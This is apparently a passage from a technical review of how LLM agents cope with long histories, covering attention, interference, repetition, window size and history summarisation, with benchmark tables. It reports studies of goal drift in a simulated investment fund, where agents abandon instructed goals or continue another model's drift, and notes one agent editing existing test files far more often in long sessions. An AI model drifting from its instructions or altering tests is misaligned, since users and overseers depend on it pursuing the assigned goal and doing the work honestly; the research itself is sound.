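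A separate test measured success directly. Llama-3.1-70B attempted each of 30 household tasks five times under each of four arrangements, for 150 runs per arrangement. Three of the arrangements shortened the message history but kept the standing instructions and the four most recent messages.

| History kept | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Recent messages only | 22.0% |
| Recent messages and the plan | 20.7% |
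| Recent messages, with automatic reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan recovered none of the lost success. The differences in success among the three shortened histories are too small to interpret, especially since Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks and so report no margins of error. They also caution that shortening the histories removed observations and actions along with the plan, so the fall from 56.7% doesn't isolate the effect of losing the plan. In another small experiment, repeatedly putting the plan back into the prompt changed the result by at most one solved task in 30.

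These results may differ from those of the coding reminders because the agents had different records of their work. Liu and colleagues added their reminders to an existing history, so the agent could still see which files it had changed. The household agent had lost most of its history. If its plan included heating an egg, it couldn't tell from the plan whether it had already heated the egg or where it had left it. Mehta and Datta recommend preserving more of the task state, including important tool results and unfinished subgoals.

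## Would a larger context window solve the problem?

Mehta and Datta's household agent solved far fewer tasks when it lost most of its history. Windows of a million tokens can now prevent this loss in many runs, but a model may use a long text less well than a short one, even when all of it fits. A complete history also includes every useless action, and the model may be inclined to repeat what it sees there.

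### How a model finds one fact in a long text

Most language models are transformers, which draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. At each point in the text, the model computes a score $s_i$ for how well each earlier position $i$ matches the current one. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. It does this many times over, in every one of its layers.

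None of these weights is exactly zero. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every stored entry takes part in every attention calculation and the standard design cannot suppress particular entries. Outdated text therefore keeps taking some weight from current text.

Suppose an agent has run the same test many times and needs the latest result. The older results look much like it, so they get similar scores. Let the latest result score 3 points more than each of $m$ older ones, and ignore the rest of the text. Its weight is then

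$$\alpha_{\text{latest}} = \frac{1}{1 + m e^{-3}}$$

which is 91% with two older results and 17% with 99. The latest result still gets about twenty times the weight of any single older one, but the older ones together outweigh it. Real models combine many such averages and can learn sharper distinctions, so the example shows the direction of the problem but not its size.

### Old values that compete with new ones

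Psychologists call this proactive interference: earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for it with a stream of updates to 46 categories. The stream might pair "visual art" with Pollock, later with Basquiat and later still with seascape, with updates to other categories in between. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly older values from the same category, until the load became so heavy that models also invented values.

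More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second version that kept the length fixed and changed only the number of categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect when it had to report two categories and got less than 5% right when it had to report all 46. Length can't explain that drop, and neither can the number of old values competing with each answer, which also stayed the same. This version therefore mainly shows that models have trouble tracking many things at once.

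Telling the models to ignore the older values barely helped. Larger models did better, but models with larger windows did not.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar streams and asked for either the first value or the latest. Average accuracy was about 94% on both questions with three values per category, but with 300 it fell to 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models coped better with first values, whereas in comparable tests with people, new information usually disrupts memory of old information more than old information disrupts memory of new.

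This is the wrong bias for an agent, which usually needs to know what a file contains now, not what it contained at the start. But the averages include many small and old models. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. Few agents also encounter a value that changes 300 times, and an agent that edits a file five times is near the easy end of this test.

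Sometimes the text doesn't contain the current value, and the model has to work it out from a series of changes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent updates it can carry out before writing down an intermediate result. This may be why even large models in the running-sum experiments could add up so few words without reasoning. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that agents similarly struggled to track and update changing states over many steps. They also did worse when the answer was in dense tool output, even when the total length was the same.

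### More text around the same problem

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of length by adding text without making the problem harder. It put the facts needed to solve a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. It also tested whether the model could recite the facts word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the facts correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in solving them was still 24.2% lower than with the short version.

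The filler in that test was essays, which might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell. They then blocked attention to the filler, so that the model could use only the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the facts and the question. On programming problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 7.3% with 30,000 blocked tokens.

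Competition for attention can't explain this result, because the filler received no attention weight. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models less able to handle some positions in a long text than others. The commercial models they tested with blank spaces were generally less affected. GPT-4o still added three numbers perfectly with 30,000 spaces inserted, although it lost 7 points on school mathematics.

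One remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. A short restatement can evidently work better than the full text, as long as it includes all the relevant facts.

Agents gather their own text as they work, so Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, varied the amount there was to find. One task is to collect the details of every final exam from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the number of courses and emails grows. Here is the percentage of tasks completed as the material grows from 8,000 tokens to 256,000:

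| Model | Window | 8K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |

Gemini's window was about four times as long as the largest version, so its decline almost certainly wasn't caused by text no longer fitting. Up to 128,000 tokens, Claude did better than Gemini even though its window was a fifth of the size.

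These figures overstate the effect of length, because larger sets of emails also contain more exams, which gives the agents more chances to miss one. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls largely stopped rising, so the agents examined a smaller share of the material.

LOCA-bench also shows a problem that a larger window would fix. Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2, which had two of the smallest windows, called tools more often than the other models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this largely to the harness cutting off the oldest text, so that the agents had to fetch the missing information again.

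### Is it the length or the number of steps?

A longer run usually has both more text and more steps, and either could cause the failures. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the two with tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. One setup gave the model one operation per turn and kept its full history. A second used the same operations and number of turns but showed the model only recent history and a record of the current state. A third put all the operations in a single message.

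Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened history. With everything in one message, the odds started lower but fell at a similar rate to the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not length, drives the decline.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that length is harmless. Shortening the history also removed information, so the result shows only that losing this information hurt performance more than the shorter input helped. In the other two arrangements, length and the number of operations rose together. Most of the nine models were also small or old by current standards.

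*ProgramDistill* (2026) uses coding tasks in which each repair depends on others. Most of the growth in prompt size came by the time a task needed four levels of repair. Beyond that, prompts hardly grew, but scores kept falling. Scores also fell as the number of levels increased among runs with prompts of similar length. Among runs of the same task, those with longer prompts did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.11. That correlation is weak, but we would expect it to be negative if length were the main problem.

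A long context does some harm by itself, but much of the trouble on long tasks comes from having more to do, which a larger window would not change.

### How models learn to continue a pattern

A full history also shows the model what it did before. During training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and text often repeats itself. For example, a name that appears once in an article will probably appear again, with the same surname after the same first name.

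Models learn to exploit this through induction heads, which are parts of the attention mechanism that continue repeated sequences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again. The induction head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the word after the first one, and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

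How much a model gains from this habit depends on its training text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes how often a token recurs from how reliably the same token follows it, written $P(B \mid A, B, \ldots, A)$. Both are presumably high in an agent's log, since the same tool names, file paths and error messages recur in the same order.

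*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the more often a sentence had already appeared, the more likely a model was to produce it again, especially if the sentence had a high probability at the start. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the same effect in larger models. Even the probability of a string of random tokens could rise from near zero to near one after enough repeats.

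Models also have some protection against this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons that become more active during repeated text. When the researchers held the activity of those neurons at its earlier level, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell by up to 70%. So the neurons normally seem to keep the model from becoming too sure that a pattern will continue.

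Loops that look identical can also arise in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), a model's confidence was high from the first cycle when it fell into a loop on its own. When examples in the prompt led it to produce the same loop, its confidence started low and rose with each cycle.

This research is about words, and its findings may not apply directly to actions. A model that has just read "no results found" may repeat the search that followed that message last time, but it may also reason about the message and try something else. To find out whether repetition affects a model's choices, researchers need a task in which doing well requires something other than copying past actions.

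### Ten buttons and fifty tries

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used a standard problem of this kind, the multi-armed bandit. The agent has fifty presses to earn as much as it can from ten buttons, whose average payoffs differ and are unknown to it. Its prompt lists every earlier press and its reward. To do well, the agent has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then keep pressing it.

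To measure frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues wrote the histories themselves. They began with random presses and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The model was Google's Gemma 2, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For each history, they recorded which button the model chose and how uncertain it was, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{a} p(a) \log p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability the model gives to button $a$. Entropy is highest when all ten buttons are equally likely and zero when one button has probability 1.

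The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of how much reward the button had given. Its entropy fell as the repeats increased, which means that repetition alone made its choices more certain. The largest model chose the most frequent button 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and additional repeats made its choices less certain.

The largest model had a different weakness when it played for itself. It settled early on the best button it had found and stopped trying new ones. Schmied and colleagues measured the share of buttons each model tried at least once. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. With twenty buttons, even the largest tried only 45%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about a quarter of the ten buttons.

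Frequency bias and greedy choice can both make an agent repeat the same actions. An agent with frequency bias would repeat a useless search because the search appears so often in its history. A greedy agent would repeat a search that once returned something, even though an untried tool might do better. Clear evidence that the search has failed should make the greedy agent stop repeating it, but not the agent with frequency bias.

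The models also often failed to act on correct reasoning. Their reasoning was right 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they took the greedy action anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's "All failed" turn was a similar case.

Window size has little to do with these failures, because a list of a hundred button presses fits easily into any current model's window. Increasing model size looks more promising, since a 27-billion-parameter model, still small by today's standards, had lost most of the frequency bias. Early commitment may be harder to remove. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to play bandit games and raised their average results to the level of standard algorithms. But the trained models often did this by playing more greedily, and they were more likely than untrained ones to give up on the best button early and never return to it.

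### The Pokémon player

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, contains the best-known account of a long history leading an agent to repeat old actions. The agent played the video game Pokémon Blue and ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take in more than a million tokens. But once the agent's context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

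Google calls the observation anecdotal, and the report gives no count of repeated actions. It also doesn't compare the agent with one in the same position but with a shorter history. An agent with a very long context may be stuck on a hard part of the game, where any player would repeat actions.

The model could still plan with a long context. The agent could hand mazes and puzzles to separate copies of Gemini, which often worked with more than 100,000 tokens and found routes of up to 150 actions. The agent also finished the game despite repeating itself. It took 813 hours on the first run, while its developer was still adjusting the harness, and 406.5 hours on the second, when the harness didn't change. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes similar repetition in coding agents, which reread files and repeated failed tool calls more often as their conversations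 grew.

### Is it the length of the history or what it contains?

Experiments on drift come closer to separating these two. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the agent's real goal was to keep its portfolio's carbon emissions low, but its instructions were to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agent then had to notice that the fund had reached that size, sell the high-emission stocks and return to its real goal. By then, its history was full of profit-seeking trades.

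All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed almost entirely on course after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). The agents were more likely to leave old stocks unsold than to buy the wrong new ones.

Arike and colleagues then replaced the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all models drifted far less, and drift rose only slightly as the message grew. Distance from the original instructions was therefore not the main cause of the drift.

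In another version, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these nonsense replies, which they take as a sign that agents imitate the pattern of their past behaviour. They call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The evidence is also limited because this version tests whether the agent copies a format more than whether it adopts a goal. An agent that imitates nonsense can't trade at all, and that counts as complete drift.

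Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift at each step as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}} - B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ the money in stocks that don't, and $B_{\text{total}}$ the whole budget. For a fully invested fund, this is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

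This time the agents' goal was profit, but for 30 steps they received news and emails urging them to care about the environment instead. The newer models hardly drifted. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal completely. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did so.

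The result is harder to interpret because the new agent takes over a portfolio as well as a history. In the harder version, most of the models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks that GPT-4o-mini had left behind. That looks more like overlooking unfinished work than imitation, although GPT-5.1's results show that there was enough time to sell the stocks.

Another test gives clearer evidence that the history itself matters. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions so that the goal was low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. With reasoning on, Claude switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In this test, the models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely, so unsold stocks can't explain the failures.

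The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, most newer models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They ran each condition only five times in the emergency room and ten times in the trading simulation, so differences between individual models are uncertain.

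Self-conditioning, the tendency to make new errors after seeing old ones, is also caused by the content of the history. In both cases, a larger window would preserve the text that causes the problem.

### From 200,000 tokens to a million

The most direct test of a larger window comes from a study at Meta, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*. Their agents fixed up to 40 software issues in a row from the same project without starting a new session. The conversation carried over from one issue to the next, while the code went back to the right starting version each time. The same agents also attempted each issue in a fresh session. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with fresh sessions:

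| Model | Success in fresh sessions | Change with a 200K window | Change with a 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 | −15.1 |

With the smaller window, the harness had to summarise the history repeatedly. With the larger one, it kept nearly everything, up to about 900,000 tokens, and all three models did worse. Information lost in the summaries therefore can't be the main reason that models perform worse in long sessions.

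The agents' behavior offers some clues. In a continuing session, they inspected fewer files and began editing sooner. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, this was mostly efficient because they already knew the project. DeepSeek became careless and changed existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions. With the larger window, all three put in even less effort.

In a separate set of tasks on a simulated phone, agents wrote small scripts and reused them later. One script stopped after 130 contacts, and agents reused it in later tasks without checking that limit. An agent can therefore repeat an old mistake through a saved script, even if it doesn't repeat any of its earlier actions. Runs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the limits may not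 account for the whole gap.

A very small window also caused problems. When Froger and colleagues cut the window for the phone tasks from 200,000 tokens to 32,000, success in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points. In continuing sessions, two of the three models also wrote more text per task than in fresh sessions, because they had to regenerate what the summaries had dropped.

Enlarging a window that is too small should help agents like these. It prevents the refetching that happens when the harness cuts off text the agent still needs. It can't prevent loops in which the earlier answer is still visible, such as the third search in the server run, and past some point the extra history does more harm than good. The Meta results don't show where that point is, since they come from testing small and large windows on different tasks. That point probably also depends on how much of the old text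 matters. The software issues were separate jobs, so an agent could do without most of its history, but it might need far more of it for a single job of the same length.

Several of these effects are weaker in newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 recalls the latest of many values almost as well as the first, most of the frequency bias disappears in larger models, and GPT-5.1 recovers from another agent's drift. With a window of 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept almost the same average success rates over dozens of tasks, but they became less consistent. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the issues on all three attempts in fresh sessions, but only 36.9% in continuing ones.

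## What goes missing when the history is summarised?

In Froger and colleagues' study, the agents that did well with repeated summaries were fixing separate software issues. In a single long job, the summary must keep everything the agent still needs, including which step it has reached.

### Summaries of summaries

The harness in Chen and colleagues' DeLoop experiments compacts the history once it exceeds a threshold, usually 4,096 tokens. A summary then stands in for the middle of the history, while the standing instructions, the user's task and the last six messages stay as they were. The agent's own model writes the summary, and its prompt tells it to keep exact values, tool results and the actions already taken. At the next compaction, the model summarises this summary along with the newer steps, so a fact from the first few steps reaches the agent at the end only if every summary keeps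 it.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose prompts Min and colleagues reproduce, uses one prompt to write the first summary and another to update it. The update prompt tells the model to preserve all existing information but also lets it remove anything "no longer relevant". The model has to judge relevance without knowing what the rest of the task will need.

Harnesses also differ in when they compact. Some wait until the window is almost full, so the agent works for many steps with stale and mistaken text in its context. Others compact at fixed intervals, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that this often happens in the middle of a subgoal, when the agent still needs the details.

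*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules that agents were supposed to follow during long runs. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, so the first compaction removed about as many rules as the next nine combined. A rule that gets into the first summary seems to have a good chance of staying. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, only $3 \times (2/3)^{10} \approx 0.05$ rules would have been left after ten, instead of about one.

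### True statements that lose the agent's place

A summary can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose an agent has to move four monthly reports to an archive. For each one, it must copy the report, compare the copy with the original, and delete the original only if they match. Here is an invented history at the moment of compaction:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy January | Copied |
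| 2 | Compare January | Identical |
| 3 | Delete the original of January | Deleted |
| 4 | Copy February | Copied |
| 5 | Compare February | Three rows missing from the copy |
| 6 | Copy February again | Copied |

The summary might read: "Finished January. Copied February and compared it with the original. The first copy lacked three rows. March and April remain."

Every statement in the summary is true, but it leaves out the order of events. The agent compared February before making the second copy, so it should now compare again. The summary would read the same if the agent had already done so. An agent that reads it could reasonably copy February a third time, or delete the original. If the second copy is faulty too, deleting the original destroys the only complete version. One more sentence, saying that the agent had not yet compared the second copy, would have prevented this.

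Chen and colleagues put this ambiguity into a short proof. Let $\delta$ be the smallest probability, over all the actions the agent takes after compaction, that an action is a loop given the text the agent can see. If the agent takes $W$ such actions and makes at most $\varepsilon$ loops per task on average, then $\varepsilon \ge \delta\,\mathbb{E}[W]$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

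With $\delta = 0.2$, an agent that averages no more than one loop per task can take at most five actions after compaction. To average fewer loops, it must take fewer actions, get better information, or make better use of the information it has. The bound is loose in practice, because a single action that is certain to be new makes $\delta$ zero.

### Loops with and without compaction

To see how often agents loop in practice, Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks with different treatments of the history.

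| History | Runs with at least one loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Summarised above 4,096 tokens | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| Summarised above 2,048 tokens | 64.7% | 20.0% |
| Cut off at 4,096 tokens, with no summary | 65.3% | 18.0% |

Compaction at 4,096 tokens raised the share of actions that were exact loops from 6.6% to 24.8%. But the share that were near-duplicates, such as the same search with a slightly different argument, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%.

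The larger Qwen3 models also looped more when their history was summarised. The share of runs with loops rose from 33.3% to 42.9% for Qwen3-14B and from 26.0% to 38.5% for Qwen3-32B, and the share of tasks solved fell by about nine percentage points for each. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, looping in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3% over all 300 tasks, but many of those runs were too short for compaction to happen. On the tasks where compaction happened, the rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%. This second comparison probably overstates the effect a little, because a run that loops early grows longer and is then more likely to trigger compaction.

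Runs that looped failed more often in all six models that Chen and colleagues compared this way, each with compaction on:

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
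| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

The gap is widest for the most capable models, which rarely fail without looping. But these figures don't compare looping and loop-free runs of the same task, and hard tasks make both loops and failure more likely. Looping does use up turns. For Qwen3-8B, looping runs had 10.5 more actions than loop-free ones, in a setting that allowed only 30 turns.

### Deleting the record of one call

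Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a missing record causes the repetition. They chose 300 points after compaction where Qwen3-8B was about to take its next action, and made two copies of the input at each point. One copy kept the most recent completed call and its result, and the other omitted both. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Because the copies were otherwise identical, this is strong evidence that deleting the record can cause loops.

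They then asked whether the record had to be complete. At 150 other points, where the agent had actually looped, they rewrote the record in several ways:

| What the input contained | Samples that repeated the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and result | 15.3% |
| One line stating the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same line inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent had run the call | 18.9% |
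| No record | 43.3% |

A one-line record worked almost as well as the original text, so a short summary could in principle prevent most of the repeats that come from deletion. But the record's effect weakens as the run goes on. A further test used 150 points where the model had looped in the original run. The model repeated the call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after running it, and in 16.5% of samples taken at the point where it had looped, although the record was still there.

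Missing records explain only part of the looping under compaction. Chen and colleagues reconstructed what the model could see at each step and found that 25.2% of compacted runs repeated a call that was still visible word for word. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that the harness had summarised. The first figure is close to the 29.0% for agents with a full history, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the additional loops come from summarised calls. But compacted agents repeat a visible call in nearly as many runs as agents with a full history, even though they can see fewer of their past calls.

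Adding more information about past actions to the summaries did not bring looping close to the full-history rate, which suggests the problem is not simply that the summaries list too few actions. Chen and colleagues tried summaries with a trace of every executed call, with warnings about past actions, and with a ledger of actions already tried. The agent looped on 52.0%, 54.0% and 62.7% of tasks respectively, compared with 57.3% for the standard summary. They ran each variant only once, on 300 tasks, so the differences between them could be chance. On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a structured trace of past actions gave the highest loop rate of the five methods tested.

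Chen and colleagues infer that the agent often fails to use a record it has, so they trained the model instead of improving the summaries. The agent repeated calls that were still visible to it, which directly supports their inference. The ledgers are weaker evidence because they may have had gaps if the model wrote them itself, as it wrote the standard summaries.

### When dropping old turns works as well

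Min and colleagues compared summarising with simply dropping the oldest turns until the rest fits. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as a phone and a payment service. The apps keep their data, so an agent can usually look up what it has lost. With MiniMax-M3 on 147 tasks, dropping old turns did as well as summarising or slightly better at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did better only at the smallest budget, below 4,000 tokens, by 72.8% to 42.2%. Neither method did as well as keeping the full history.

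This result doesn't hold for every model or set of tasks. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna a month later. The table combines both studies' success rates on the same 168 AppWorld test tasks, with a budget of 4,096 tokens and OpenClaw's prompts for the summaries:

| Model | Full history | Summaries | Oldest turns dropped |
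|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 85.7% | 71.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 82.7% | 46.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 78.6% | 53.2% |

Task difficulty explains some of the variation. On easy tasks, MiniMax-M3 did slightly better when old turns were dropped than when they were summarised (92.1% against 87.7%), but on hard tasks it did much worse (33.3% against 60.3%). The last few turns probably contain most of what an agent needs for an easy task. GPT-5.6 Luna took 30.0 steps on average when the harness dropped old turns, compared with 12.1 with its full history, probably because it used many of those steps to recover what it had lost.

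Still, deleting information outright beat summarising it by 12 points for Kimi, which should never happen if lost facts were the only problem. Min and colleagues suggest that a sequence of actions and results shows the agent where it is in the task, and that a summary replaces this sequence with a description of past progress and future plans.

### Failing to recognise the end

They tested this idea at the last decision before a run ended. For each run with at least one compaction, they kept the task and the decision point fixed, changed only the form of the history, and sampled ten possible next actions. These are the results with a budget of about 2,000 tokens:

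| History | Ended the task | Ended it in the required form |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66.6% | 60.6% |
| Summarised | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| Oldest turns dropped | 77.2% | 68.1% |

With a summary, the agent more often kept working or added an answer the task didn't ask for. The deficit persisted at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The figure for dropped turns is harder to interpret because the test covers only moments when a run ended, so an agent that tended to stop too early would score well.

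The summary's format may itself lead the agent to do more work. OpenClaw's template has a heading for next steps, and a model that has to fill it in may invent something for the agent to do. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't tell a plan the summariser made up from a fact a tool returned. Min and colleagues didn't test whether removing the heading would make agents stop on time.

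The effect of summaries isn't limited to the end of a run. At every decision until the next compaction, Min and colleagues sampled 24 possible actions and compared the agent's choices with those it made from the full history. They used total variation distance,

$$d(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

where $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities of action $a$ under the two histories. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets of choices don't overlap. After a correction for sampling noise, it was 0.149 when the input contained an older summary and the recent steps word for word. It rose to 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and to 0.289 when the input left them out altogether. Summarising the recent steps therefore shifted the agent's choices about 60% as much as deleting them.

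The harm from summarising appears in the agent's next action. Min and colleagues restored 590 compaction points and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either with the new summary or with the text it replaced. With the summary, the first action ran into an error about 11 more times per 100 attempts than with the original text. Repeated calls rose by only about 3 per 100 on the first action, then rose further on the second. Plausibly, the agent tries to use something it no longer has, gets an error, and then looks it up again.

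### How much depends on the summariser

Changing the instructions for the summary can recover much of the loss. Min and colleagues had a model compare summaries that led to fewer errors and repeats with summaries that led to more, then rewrite OpenClaw's summary prompt. With the new prompt, Kimi's success rate rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its rate with the full history. The model, tools and budget were the same, which strongly suggests that the change in memory design caused the improvement.

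Some of that gain may have little to do with memory, though. The rewritten prompt includes facts about AppWorld, such as which app stores the user's contacts and which call ends a task. A summary that passes on those facts helps the agent complete the benchmark's tasks as well as recall the run. *CompactionRL* (2026) provides separate evidence that the summariser matters, reporting a large difference in final performance when only the model that wrote the summaries changed.

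### The price of looking things up again

Agents that can look up lost information may still finish the job, so the harm from losing it can be missed if only success rates are measured. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, measured that harm in an artificial planning environment. The agent had 24 turns to complete ten jobs with hidden constraints, such as a requirement to do one job after another. Three of its tools looked up information and the fourth carried out a job. Before each turn, the harness deleted the oldest turns until about a fifth of the history remained. It wrote no summary, so the deleted information was certainly missing.

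GPT-5.5's lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per run, while its attempts to carry out jobs barely changed. It completed 80% of the jobs with the full history and 85% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. With only ten pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 21, so compaction may still have lowered its completion rate by a few points. Lookups rose for all three models on both kinds of task, and five of the six increases were statistically significant.

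Liu then restored particular facts to see which ones mattered. This test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not GPT-5.5:

| What the agent could see | Tool calls per run | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 38.8 | 86% |
| Recent turns only | 72.9 | 66% |
| Recent turns and facts the tools could supply again | 35.8 | 80% |
| Recent turns and facts found only in the history | 69.0 | 78% |

Restoring to the summary the facts that the tools could supply cut the agent's calls by about half, so it made no more calls than it did with the full history. Restoring facts found only in the history, such as how many times a job had already failed, helped the agent complete more jobs but saved few calls. When the summary left those facts out, the agent couldn't look them up and had to work without them.

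A good summary avoided nearly all of the harm from deleting turns. When software replaced the deleted turns with a list of the facts they contained, within the same budget, DeepSeek made 39.0 calls and completed 83% of the jobs. The software didn't use a language model, so this result doesn't show that a model would write an equally good list.

In another experiment, Liu kept the list's format but replaced the facts about jobs and resources with invented ones about things that didn't exist. DeepSeek's lookups rose from 20.4 with the true list to 31.9 with the false one, which was 18% more than with no list. Completion again didn't measurably change. For GPT-5.5, the false list was worse than the true one but no worse than no list.

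There were no extra lookups in ALFWorld, the benchmark of household tasks, where deleting old turns changed the number of lookups by only −0.13 per run. Liu attributes this to the agent being able to see most of what it needed again. That is plausible, but the agents completed only 10.0% of tasks with the full history and 8.9% without it, so they aren't a good test of how much harm losing the history does.

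### A few summaries do most of the harm

The September study by Min and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 attempt 90 AppWorld tasks three times each. As the budget shrank, the share of tasks that a model solved all three times fell much faster than the share it solved at least once. If a model solves a task with probability $p$, these two outcomes have probabilities

$$p^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-p)^3$$

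At $p = 0.8$, they are 51% and 99%. We would expect this pattern if compaction made success less certain on many tasks but impossible on only a few.

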